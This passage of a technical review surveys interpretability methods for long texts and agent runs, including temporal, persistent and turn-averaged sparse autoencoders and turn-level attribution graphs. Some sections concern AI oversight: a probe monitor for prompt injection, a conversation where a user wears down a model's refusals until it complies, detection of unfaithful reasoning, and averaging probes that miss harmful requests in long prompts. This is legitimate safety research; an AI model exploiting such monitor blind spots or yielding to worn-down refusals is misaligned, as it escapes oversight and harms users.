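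The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while methods based on the model's confidence and similar signals stayed below 0.60. It is still too weak to use as an alarm, because catching 95% of the faulty Python lines would mean also flagging 78% of the correct ones. Some of its success may also come from prompt length alone. GPT-4o, which labeled the lines, was instructed to mark every line after the first logical mistake as wrong too, so faulty lines tend to come late, when the prompt is longer and more features are active. The number of active features is one of the classifier's inputs.

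In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep the whole text but trace only selected tokens. They want to find cases where a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer. In each sentence of the reasoning, they look for tokens where the model was uncertain what to write next. They replace each of these with an alternative, let the model complete the sentence from there, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. The graph for the sentence then includes only features at the positions with the largest effects.

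An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of the four datasets on an 80 GB GPU. Tracing only selected tokens cut the number traced by 62 to 69% and peak memory by about half, and the resulting detector was right in 69 to 78% of cases. But this saving is a constant factor, so if the same share held for 100,000 tokens, more than 30,000 would still have to be traced. The graph also omits any feature at a position that the selection missed, however much that feature mattered.

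Using resampling to choose which step of an agent's run to trace reduces the number of graphs but not the size of each one. By step 120, the bug-fixing agent's text is about 180,000 tokens long, and the cause of the next token may be anywhere in it.

The trace may also end too early. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues study simpler methods that only score how much each input token mattered to the output. They find that the model's own intermediate reasoning receives much of the score, leaving little for the original input. For the bug-fixing agent, such a method might attribute the edit to the agent's statement at step 119 that the test must be wrong, and give almost no weight to the error message that led to it. The computation these methods require also grows with the square of the output's length.

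### Attention over long texts

Most attention weights in a long text are tiny, so a program might find the few positions that matter before the tracing begins. Stream, a method by Rosser and colleagues, uses this idea. It divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence. For each block, it splits the earlier text into stretches, drops those with the weakest attention scores, and repeats this on the rest until only a fixed number of blocks remain. Time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and memory grows in proportion to it. Stream repeats the whole search to find the smallest number of blocks it can keep without changing the model's next two tokens.

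Stream removed 97 to 99% of the attention links on reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a small DeepSeek model. Rosser and colleagues also hid a fact in a long text and asked Gemma 3 1B to retrieve it, which it could still do with 90 to 96% of the links removed. In a text of 1,000 tokens, they compared the links left when retrieval barely succeeded with those left when it failed, and found two routes by which the fact seemed to reach the output.

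Rosser and colleagues say Stream can handle 100,000 tokens on consumer hardware, but their experiments stop at about 20,000. Checking that two tokens stay unchanged is also a weak test for an agent's command, which may take dozens. At some settings, the model could no longer retrieve facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens, and the heads that looked most important varied with text length. Stream covers attention but not the MLPs. It can narrow down where the model got its information, which would leave a researcher fewer positions to include in an attribution graph, but no one has yet shown that the two methods work together on a long run.

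*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model so that its heads attend to fewer positions. A retrained version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context window of 8,192 tokens kept only about 0.4% of its attention links active and predicted text about as well as the ordinary version. However, any explanation then applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the one people use. The paper describes interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge, and the bug-fixing agent's text reaches 300,000.

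## Sparse features that persist from token to token

Tracing a long text would be easier if the same few features stayed active while the text stayed on one subject. A researcher could then follow one "billing" feature through the bug-fixing agent's text instead of a new set of features at every token. Features in ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rarely persist this way. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 50 features in one public SAE that respond to the word "the". SAEs also have features for broader concepts, but these often fire at scattered positions, according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026).

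The sentence "The invoice is short, so the total fails." has ten tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. An SAE might have a billing feature that is active only on "invoice" and "total", and a punctuation feature that is active only on the comma and the full stop. The punctuation feature should switch on and off like this, but the billing feature arguably should stay active from "invoice" onwards, because the rest of the sentence is about billing.

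### The independence assumption

During training, a standard SAE receives activations one token at a time, usually in shuffled order. With $h_t$ for the activation at token $t$, $z_t$ for its feature coefficients and $D$ for the dictionary of directions, the loss over a text is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \lVert h_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \beta R(z_t) \right),$$

where $R$ penalises active features and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. (Some SAEs cap the number of active features instead, which makes no difference here.) No term involves two tokens, so the loss would be the same if every token came from a different book.

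Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret this loss as a statistical model. Minimising it amounts to finding the most probable features for the given activations, if one assumes in advance that

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\beta R(z_t)\right).$$

The product means that the features at one token carry no information about the features at the next. If the billing feature is active on a tenth of all tokens, it has a one in ten chance of being active on the next token, whether or not it is active now. A run of ten active tokens would then have a probability of one in ten billion. Every factor also has the same form, which implies that activations late in a text need no more features than early ones.

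Lubana and colleagues found that the number of directions in which activations vary grows with position in the text. They could also express up to 80% of the variance of an activation as a combination of the activations at the previous 500 tokens. By comparison, any 500 vectors would capture only about a fifth of the variance of a random vector in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. They also proved that an SAE with too few active features must give different sets of features to activations that are almost the same. A gradually changing topic would then appear as a series of features that switch on and off.

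An SAE that encodes each token independently can still have persistent features. Attention has already mixed earlier text into $h_t$, so the SAE can represent the topic at every token if it uses one of its few active features for it. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) let each feature's activation at the previous token contribute to the current reconstruction. This removed at most 0.89% of the remaining error in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and about 0.40% in Gemma-2-2B, so encoding tokens independently worsens reconstruction very little. The stronger objection concerns which features the SAE learns, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

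### Splitting off what the context predicts

The remedy that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

$$h_t \approx D z_t^{\text{pred}} + D z_t^{\text{new}}.$$

An attention step compares the current activation with earlier ones and builds the predictable part as a weighted mix of them. A standard SAE then encodes what is left. Training minimises

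$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - D(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}}) \rVert^2 + \beta R(z_t^{\text{new}}),$$

so only the new part has to be sparse, and only the new part is assumed to be independent over time. "Predictable" is a slightly generous word for the other part. The method uses the current activation to choose which earlier ones to mix, so it measures what the past can express, and doesn't make a forecast before the token arrives.

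Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B as it processed text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. To see what each part captures, they separated the slow changes in a story's activations from the fast ones. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow changes, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, the predictable parts were similar only among tokens from the same event. In chats, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, even though the method was trained on a version of the model without chat training.

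### Rewarding similarity between neighbours

Temporal SAEs, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, still encode each token separately and change only the training. They set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and leave the rest as "low-level". The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level ones fill in what is missing. A contrastive term then compares neighbouring tokens. A training batch holds $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts. With $z_t^{(i)}$ for the high-level features of the later token in pair $i$ and $\mathrm{sim}$ for cosine similarity, the term is

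$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}$$

plus a mirror-image term that starts from the earlier token. The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could satisfy the loss with features that never change. When Bhalla and colleagues tried a plain penalty on differences between neighbours instead, probes became 7 percentage points worse at identifying a passage's subject.

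The SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and have about 16,000 features, of which 20 are active on an average token. A feature's smoothness score is its largest jump between neighbouring tokens divided by the change in the model's activation, so a lower score is smoother. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the matching group in an SAE trained without the contrastive loss. But the low-level features became rougher, and the score for the whole dictionary only fell from 0.14 to 0.13, so the method mainly sorts features into smoother and rougher groups.

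The sorting is still useful. Probes that read only a few features identified the subject of exam questions better with Temporal SAEs than with standard SAEs. When Bhalla and colleagues combined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, the most active features changed at the boundaries between them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses Temporal SAEs to follow reasoning features during a model's reinforcement learning.

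Which features count as steady depends on the token pairs used in training. When training compared each token with a random one up to 24 positions back, instead of with its direct neighbour, probes became 11 points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

### Learning how long each feature lasts

Luo and colleagues object that Temporal SAEs fix in advance which features should be steady. Their Persistent SAE gives each feature $j$ its own coefficient $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1 and lets training set it. At each token, the encoder finds a sparse activation $a_{j,t}$ as usual, which then updates a running state:

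$$s_{j,t} = \lambda_j s_{j,t-1} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states $s_{j,t}$. The loss does not reward smoothness, so a feature gets a high $\lambda_j$ only if carrying its past state forward improves the reconstruction.

The training sequences were 256 tokens long. Most features decayed quickly. In Pythia-160M the median $\lambda$ was about 0.13, and 95% of features were below about 0.44. Without new activation, a feature's state halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$ tokens, which is less than one token for either value. The slowest example that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B, a cosmology feature, has a $\lambda$ of 0.918, so its state halves every eight tokens. Larger models tended to have slower features, but even in Pythia-12B the median was only 0.34.

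The slow features seem to track the subject of the text. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject at each token. Probes using the slowest 1% of features in Gemma-2-2B reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1%.

### The ten tokens again

The table below shows how each method might represent the sentence about the invoice. The values are made up, except those in the last two rows, which come from applying the update rule above to the activations in the first two, with $\lambda = 0.9$ for billing and $\lambda = 0.1$ for punctuation.

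| | The | invoice | is | short | , | so | the | total | fails | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, billing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard SAE, punctuation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, billing (predictable) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, billing (new) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
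| Temporal Feature Analysis, punctuation (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Temporal SAE, billing (high-level) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Temporal SAE, punctuation (low-level) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Persistent SAE, billing | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Persistent SAE, punctuation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |

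No method can detect billing at the first "The", because "invoice" comes later in the text. After that, all three keep billing fairly steady and let punctuation vary, but the steady billing values don't all come from the current position alone. The Temporal SAE's encoder receives only the activation at "so", which means a billing value there has to come from something the model represents at that position. The Persistent SAE's value at "so" comes from the method's own memory, since its encoder detected nothing there. Temporal Feature Analysis also uses information from earlier positions.

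The measurements for Persistent SAEs are consistent with this. In Gemma-2-2B, the states of the slow features scored 0.034 on smoothness, where lower is smoother. The encoder's activations for the same features scored 0.263, which is rougher than an ordinary SAE, so nearly all of the steadiness comes from the averaging. Some of the memory does reflect the model itself, though. Luo and colleagues found that after a standard feature fires, the model's own activations stay partly aligned with its direction, and this lasts much longer in continuous documents than in text made of unrelated sentences.

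### What steadiness costs

Each team reports that its method reconstructs activations about as well as a standard SAE. Temporal Feature Analysis explained 73% of the variance on stories, compared with 72% for the best standard SAE, and the two scored the same on web text and code. For Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues report 75% for Temporal SAEs and 75 to 76% for standard ones. Luo and colleagues report 73% for both Persistent and standard SAEs.

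The comparison by Luo and colleagues is less favorable to the rival methods. With half as many training tokens as Lubana and colleagues had used, Temporal Feature Analysis explained only 62% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations. Its attention step added about 1.07 billion parameters, whereas a Persistent SAE adds one per feature. The method also used almost 3,700 features per token on average, which makes its predictable part hard to read as a list of concepts. With only the 20 largest entries, it explained 29% of the variance. A Persistent SAE also has about 560 non-zero states per token, but most are small leftovers, and the 20 largest explained 69%.

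Variance explained can also miss what a model needs in order to act. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies the Temporal SAE recipe to models that control robots, treating consecutive time steps as neighbours. The contrastive loss made the results worse. It raised the similarity of neighbouring codes to 0.997, which was probably too high for them to capture the changes a robot has to react to. A lower weight on that loss might help. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the weight as a way to trade faithful reconstruction against features that suit a task. Robot control is very different from text, but an agent also has to notice changes, such as a test that just passed and now fails.

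### More causal or only smoother?

A feature can be smooth without having any effect on what the model does. The best evidence that smoother features have more effect comes from steering. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened 30 features in Gemma-2-2B and had another model grade whether the text contained the intended concept and still made sense. High-level Temporal SAE features balanced the two better than standard features, which at high strengths often made the model repeat the same token. Steering results don't show whether the model normally uses these features to produce the behaviour.

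Lubana and colleagues ran a smaller test. They arranged nine words in a grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk over the grid, from which the model learned which words are neighbours. They then replaced the representation at the last token with that of another word in the grid. When they used the predictable part, the model's next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. Standard SAE features had essentially no effect. The new part also worked for two of those four words, so the advantage did not come entirely from the predictable part.

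The test closest to agent work used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or tool result that an agent reads. Luo and colleagues took trajectories from agents built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and ran the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on them as a monitor. They used only failed attacks, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the harmful action itself. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the best detection at the end of the injected text, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on, while the slow features kept a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. A steering vector built from slow features also had the largest effect on the monitor's answer about whether to flag the trajectory. The steering changed only the monitor, so it provides no evidence about what drove the agent.

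The slow features' memory can't easily explain this result. At a $\lambda$ of 0.918, less than a trillionth of a state remains after 350 tokens. Keeping half of it would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.998. Unless some features are that slow, the signal must come mostly from later tokens that reactivate the same features. Luo and colleagues suspect that both carried-over state and reactivation contribute.

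Taking a running average of an ordinary SAE's features is simpler and also identifies the subject well. When Luo and colleagues did this with $\lambda = 0.9$, a probe on all the averaged features had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for all the features of the Persistent SAE. The averaged features were much worse at reconstruction, and a probe on a random 1% of them had an AUROC of only 0.64. Averaging may therefore be enough for an alarm that uses all the features, but the Persistent SAE is better when a person wants to inspect a small number of them.

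Steady features may also still depend on particular words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, looked for features that detect backtracking, where a model's reasoning abandons one plan and tries another. With cue words such as "wait" removed, both a standard SAE and a Temporal SAE found fewer than 5% of the cases. An SAE trained on the average activation of a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens found 66%. (Averaging over a whole turn takes this idea further.)

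### A few hundred tokens at a time

The texts in these experiments are much shorter than an agent's run. Many of the tests by Bhalla and colleagues use the last 20 tokens of exam questions. The stories that Lubana and colleagues analysed were mostly under 150 tokens, and they cut their chats off after 350 tokens, usually within the first exchange. The bug-fixing agent's whole text is more than 800 times as long as those chats. A signal that lasts 350 tokens could fade before the agent reaches the end of a single tool result.

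Over a run of that length, a direction's meaning might also change, so a feature could look steady while coming to represent something else. Training on longer sequences may not produce much slower features. When Luo and colleagues increased the training length from 32 to 512 tokens on Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda$ rose only from 0.12 to 0.15.

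## Features and attribution graphs for whole turns

A feature has a separate value at every token, even if it stays steady for a few hundred tokens, and researchers have to interpret all those values. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) instead describe each turn with a single set of features. They average the model's activations over all the tokens in a turn and train an ordinary SAE on these averages.

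With $h_t$ for the residual stream at token $t$ and $|T|$ for the number of tokens in turn $T$, the average and the training loss are

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} h_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{h} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{h})) \rVert^2,$$

where enc turns a vector into a few active features and dec turns these back into a vector. The average has as many entries as a single activation, so existing SAE code works without changes. If an SAE uses 128 features at a time, a 300-token reply has 128 feature activations to read with this method and 38,400 with a per-token SAE.

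Suppose a 100-token reply about billing contains the word "invoice" once. A direction for the topic has strength 2 at every token, and a direction for the word has strength 10 at one token. Averaging over the reply leaves the topic at strength 2 but reduces the word to 0.1. An SAE that can use only a few features for the turn will use them for the topic. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones. Temporal SAEs are trained with a reward for features that stay similar from one token to the next, whereas averaging removes most of the token-level detail before training starts.

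The SAE has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active on an average turn. Der and colleagues trained it on a late layer of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, using about 1.58 million assistant turns from real conversations with chatbots, each roughly 170 tokens long.

A turn-averaged SAE can't be used to study individual tokens within a turn. Its error was 0.097 on turn averages but 1.799 on single tokens, on a scale where always outputting zeros scores 1. An ordinary per-token SAE scored 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on turn averages.

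### Turns and tokens in one SAE

Der and colleagues tried two ways of getting both kinds of feature. The decoupled version splits each activation into the turn's average and the token's deviation from it,

$$h_t = \bar{h} + (h_t - \bar{h}),$$

and trains a separate SAE on each part. With the 128 active features divided equally between the two SAEs, the error on single tokens rose to 0.212. The split also makes attribution impossible. Changing a turn feature adds the same vector to every token in the turn, which moves the average by the same amount and leaves $h_t - \bar{h}$ as it was. The token features therefore can't respond to anything that happens to the turn features.

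The nested version is a single SAE with an inner group of 16,384 features, half the total. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert h_t - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(h_t)) \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \bar{h} - \mathrm{dec}_{\mathrm{in}}(\mathrm{enc}_{\mathrm{in}}(\bar{h})) \rVert^2,$$

so all the features together have to reconstruct single tokens, while the inner group has to reconstruct the average by itself. With equal weight on both terms ($\alpha = 1$), the error was 0.167 on tokens and 0.116 on averages, close to the SAEs that specialise in one or the other.

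### Describing a turn and recognising it

In one turn in the data, a chatbot claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The strongest per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, and none were about the mistake.

Der and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 turns, using one list of features per turn from each SAE. For the per-token and nested SAEs, they either added up each feature's activations over the turn or took its highest value, and kept the 128 strongest features. Claude wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the lists in two tasks. In one, it received a list of descriptions and had to pick the matching turn out of ten. In the other, it received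 a summary of the turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and certainty, and chose which of two lists described the turn more completely. A separate measure, which used no judge, numerically compared the wording of the descriptions with the summary.

| Feature list | Picked the right turn | Completeness comparisons won | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
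| Per-token, highest value | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.658 |
| Nested, highest value | 57.3% | 3.4% | 0.640 |

Per-token features are better for recognising a turn, because a rare word can identify it, but turn-averaged features are better for describing it. The 87.9% win rate overstates this advantage because two of the four lists in the comparison came from the nested SAE and did badly against every other list. Against the per-token list of highest values, the turn-averaged list won 79.7% of the time. The nested sum nearly matches the turn-averaged list on the numerical measure, although the judge rarely preferred the nested-sum list.

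The judge's choice also depends on how the question is posed. When Der and colleagues wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to get output in a fixed format, Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged list in only 49.1% of cases, no better than chance. A smaller judge, Haiku 4.5, preferred it in 62.7% of cases without such a start and 82.7% with one. The comparison is also partly between two ways of labelling, which may affect the result. Claude saw whole turns when describing turn-averaged features but individual highlighted tokens when describing per-token features, which encourages narrower labels.

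A label can also overstate what a feature represents. If chatbots usually get digit puzzles wrong, a feature that only detects such puzzles would also be labeled "incorrect answers". A simple test would be to give the SAE the same reply with the correct answer, 88. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this sort on ordinary SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. When they inserted a few associated words into text without any reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features that seemed to represent reasoning became active. Averaging should make a feature less sensitive to a few stray words, but the feature could still track a turn's general vocabulary. A judge's approval also doesn't mean that people can use the descriptions. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied agents that play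 a game, found in user studies that even SAE features that seemed helpful could be worse than useless to people.

### Documents of 30,000 tokens

The average has the same size for any length of text, so Der and colleagues also gave the SAE whole documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of a typical training turn. In a financial document of 26,920 tokens, the turn-averaged SAE detected stock advice, index funds, company earnings and macroeconomics. The per-token SAE detected most of these but not macroeconomics. In a computer graphics paper of 30,023 tokens, only the turn-averaged SAE detected computer graphics. Both SAEs also had active features for deep learning, which is odd because the paper's abstract is about drawing blades of grass in real time.

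These are two hand-picked examples from about 50 documents, and nearly every SAE feature found in them represents a subject or a type of writing. The examples are good evidence that the method still detects topics at this length. An agent's run usually keeps to one subject, so a researcher would need features for what the agent is doing, which are harder to show with a research paper.

### Building a graph out of turns

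In a turn-level attribution graph, each node is a feature that is active in one turn at one layer. With $T$ turns, $L$ layers and $k$ active features per turn at each layer, the graph has about $T \times L \times k$ candidate nodes. For a 250-token conversation with ten turns, SAEs at four layers and $k = 128$, this gives 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120 candidate nodes, compared with 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 in a per-token graph.

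The weight of the edge from feature $A$ to a feature $B$ at a later layer is

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|} \sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\, (\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t).$$

Here $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at token $t$, which is the same at every token in the turn for turn-averaged features. The vector $\hat{d}_A$ is the direction of $A$, scaled to length one. The gradient $g_t$ describes how a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ would affect the input to $B$, averaged over $B$'s turn. Suppose $A$ has activation 2 in a turn of four tokens, and the values of $\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t$ at those tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2. Their average is 0.15, and multiplying it by the activation gives an edge weight of 0.3.

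Dividing by the length of the source turn keeps long turns from dominating the graph, but it makes the weight an effect per token rather than a total. If a 1,000-token tool result and a 10-token user message have edges of equal weight, removing the feature from the tool result would change $B$ a hundred times as much, to the extent that the linear estimate holds.

Averaging over the whole turn would merge all 200 steps of the bug-fixing agent's run into one vector. The method works for any stretch of text, so a researcher could instead average each step's output and each tool result separately. This gives 400 stretches and 400 × 4 × 128 = 204,800 candidate nodes instead of 153.6 million. The whole run would then have about 8 billion possible edges, compared with about 3 billion in a per-token graph of 250 tokens. Each backward pass would still have to run through all 300,000 tokens, but the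 researcher would need far fewer passes and have far less to read.

Der and colleagues first checked whether such a graph can identify the instruction behind a reply. They used a system prompt (a developer's instructions to the model) with 12 paragraphs, treated each paragraph as a turn, and asked eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. When the user asked for 347 × 28, the paragraph about showing mathematical work received 7.0% of the attribution that went to the system prompt, compared with 6.2% for a neutral request. The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The paragraph with the assistant's name received 20.2% even for the neutral request, so a researcher would need to compare the two runs to notice that the mathematics paragraph mattered. Per-token and nested features gave almost the same increases.

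### From refusal to repetition in 14 turns

The main case study is a real 14-turn conversation in which a user wears down the model's refusals. The model eventually complies, then degenerates into repetitive text. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. Der and colleagues then built a small graph by hand, starting from the repetitive output and following the strongest edges back.

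At layer 21, a feature for repetitive text gets much of its input from a layer-16 feature for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules. The jailbreak feature traces back to features in earlier turns for nuclear weapons, domination and standard AI safety disclaimers. A trace with per-token features led instead to features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which have no clear connection to the output.

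The turn-level trace is much easier to follow, but it isn't necessarily correct. It comes from one conversation, and a person chose which edges to keep. It also doesn't explain why a jailbreak attempt should end in repetition rather than another refusal. The natural next experiment would be to suppress the jailbreak feature and see whether the repetition stops. The failure of the per-token trace may not generalize to other per-token SAEs, because the one that Der and colleagues trained at layer 19 of the same model had several features for jailbreaks.

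Der and colleagues tested edges in 300 other conversations of two, four or six turns. For each of the 40 strongest edges in a graph, they added a vector of length one along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target. In every graph, the change had the predicted sign in at least 95% of cases. Edge weights predicted the size of the change less well. The correlation between edge weight and measured effect was weaker for turn-averaged features than for per-token or nested ones, and it fell for all three as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute the fall to indirect effects, which a linear estimate ignores and which build up over a longer text. Part of the mismatch may come from the test itself, since an edge weight includes the feature's activation and the turn's length, whereas the added vector always has the same size.

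By contrast, completeness, or how much of the input the features account for, rose with length, as did the share of paths from input to output that run entirely through features. The reason is unclear, though a longer conversation may spread the computation over more features. A graph can therefore score higher on both measures while its individual edges become less accurate, and no one has tested edges at 14 turns, let alone 400 stretches of an agent's run. Nested features scored highest on both measures and turn-averaged features lowest, which makes the nested SAE the better choice for graphs even though its descriptions scored poorly with the judge.

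### A command of twenty tokens

An agent may write 480 tokens of reasoning and then a 20-token command. In a feature's average activation over those 500 tokens, the command has 4% of the weight. If the bug-fixing agent chooses the test file over the invoice code at the first token of the file name, that token has 0.2% of the weight, and a feature with activation 10 only there has an average of 0.02. Shuffling the activations across tokens doesn't change the average, so it can't show whether the agent decided before or after it gave its reasons.

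Averaging will still pick up the decision if the model represents it throughout the reasoning. But models sometimes concentrate information at particular tokens. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the activation at a full stop contains a summary of the sentence before it. In the rhyming example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan could be suppressed only at the line break, and averaging over the whole poem would have almost erased that position's contribution.

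Experiments on robot models give the clearest evidence that the lost detail can matter for action. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, researchers replaced robot models' activations with an SAE's reconstruction of their average over 50 action tokens. The success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 81% to 3%, although the SAE explained more than 95% of the variance. The average no longer distinguished approaching an object from grasping it. But another model did as well as before, and a third improved from 51% to 80%. For some models, the damage disappeared when the researchers used the reconstruction to adjust the original activations instead of replacing them.

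Long prompts cause a similar problem for probes that detect harmful requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that a probe that averages its scores across tokens missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts. Some probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens missed fewer than 2%, though sometimes with many false alarms.

Within a single agent step, averaging the activations can work better than using only the last token. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, try to find the step at which a failed run first went wrong. On one set of short runs, their basic score picked the right step in 39% of cases when it used each step's average activation, compared with 29% when it used only the last token. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also reports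 much worse results when locating the faulty step from the last token, and suggests that signs of an error often appear earlier, in the reasoning or while the model fills in a tool's arguments. Neither comparison shows what inside the model caused the error.

A simple remedy is to average the reasoning and the command separately. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) does this with measures of the model's uncertainty, after finding in 500 coding runs that uncertainty changes differently in the two parts. For the bug-fixing agent, separate averages would mean 600 stretches instead of 400, and the file name would be averaged with about 20 tokens instead of 500. If the file name took one token, it would still have only 5% of the weight, so the researcher would need per-token features to study the choice of file.

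*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes only what a reasoning step adds to the text before it. A decoder receives the earlier text and a few features and must reconstruct the current step, so the features don't need to encode anything the decoder can copy from the earlier text. Probes on these features predicted whether a step in school mathematics was correct with 79 to 81% accuracy, compared with 74% for combined per-token features, but had no advantage on harder problems. The features come from a copy of the language model that was trained further for this task, so they are better evidence about the text of a step than about the original model's computation.

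A turn-level graph can also be built without features or averages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) scores each earlier sentence by methods such as how much attention it receives, and gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. This way, the reasoning around a short command doesn't lower the turn's score. The program then repeats the search from the turns it has found. In one example, an airline agent promises a full refund from travel insurance. A single search finds the latest tool result, which only confirms the cancellation, while the repeated search traces the promise back to the user's statement about being ill. Across four models, repeating the search raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

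Such a graph shows which turns a statement depends on, but not which concepts the model used. Many of the transcripts came from GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, so Tang and colleagues ran them through other models. The attention for those conversations comes from these other models, so it can't establish how GPT-4.1 arrived at its answer.

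## Persona shifts during long conversations

Turn averages also let researchers track one property of a model through a whole conversation. The best-studied example is the model's persona, the character it writes as. Training makes a helpful AI assistant the default persona, and a developer can assign a different one in the system prompt. A model can drift from either one.

### Drift in the text

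Researchers first measured this drift in models' written output. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different instructions, such as to reply only in French, and had them talk for eight rounds of one message each. They then went back to each round, replaced the first copy's message with a fixed test question, and had the second copy answer it. A short program scored the answer, for example by how likely it was to be French. In 200 conversations with Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, the second copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other copy's.

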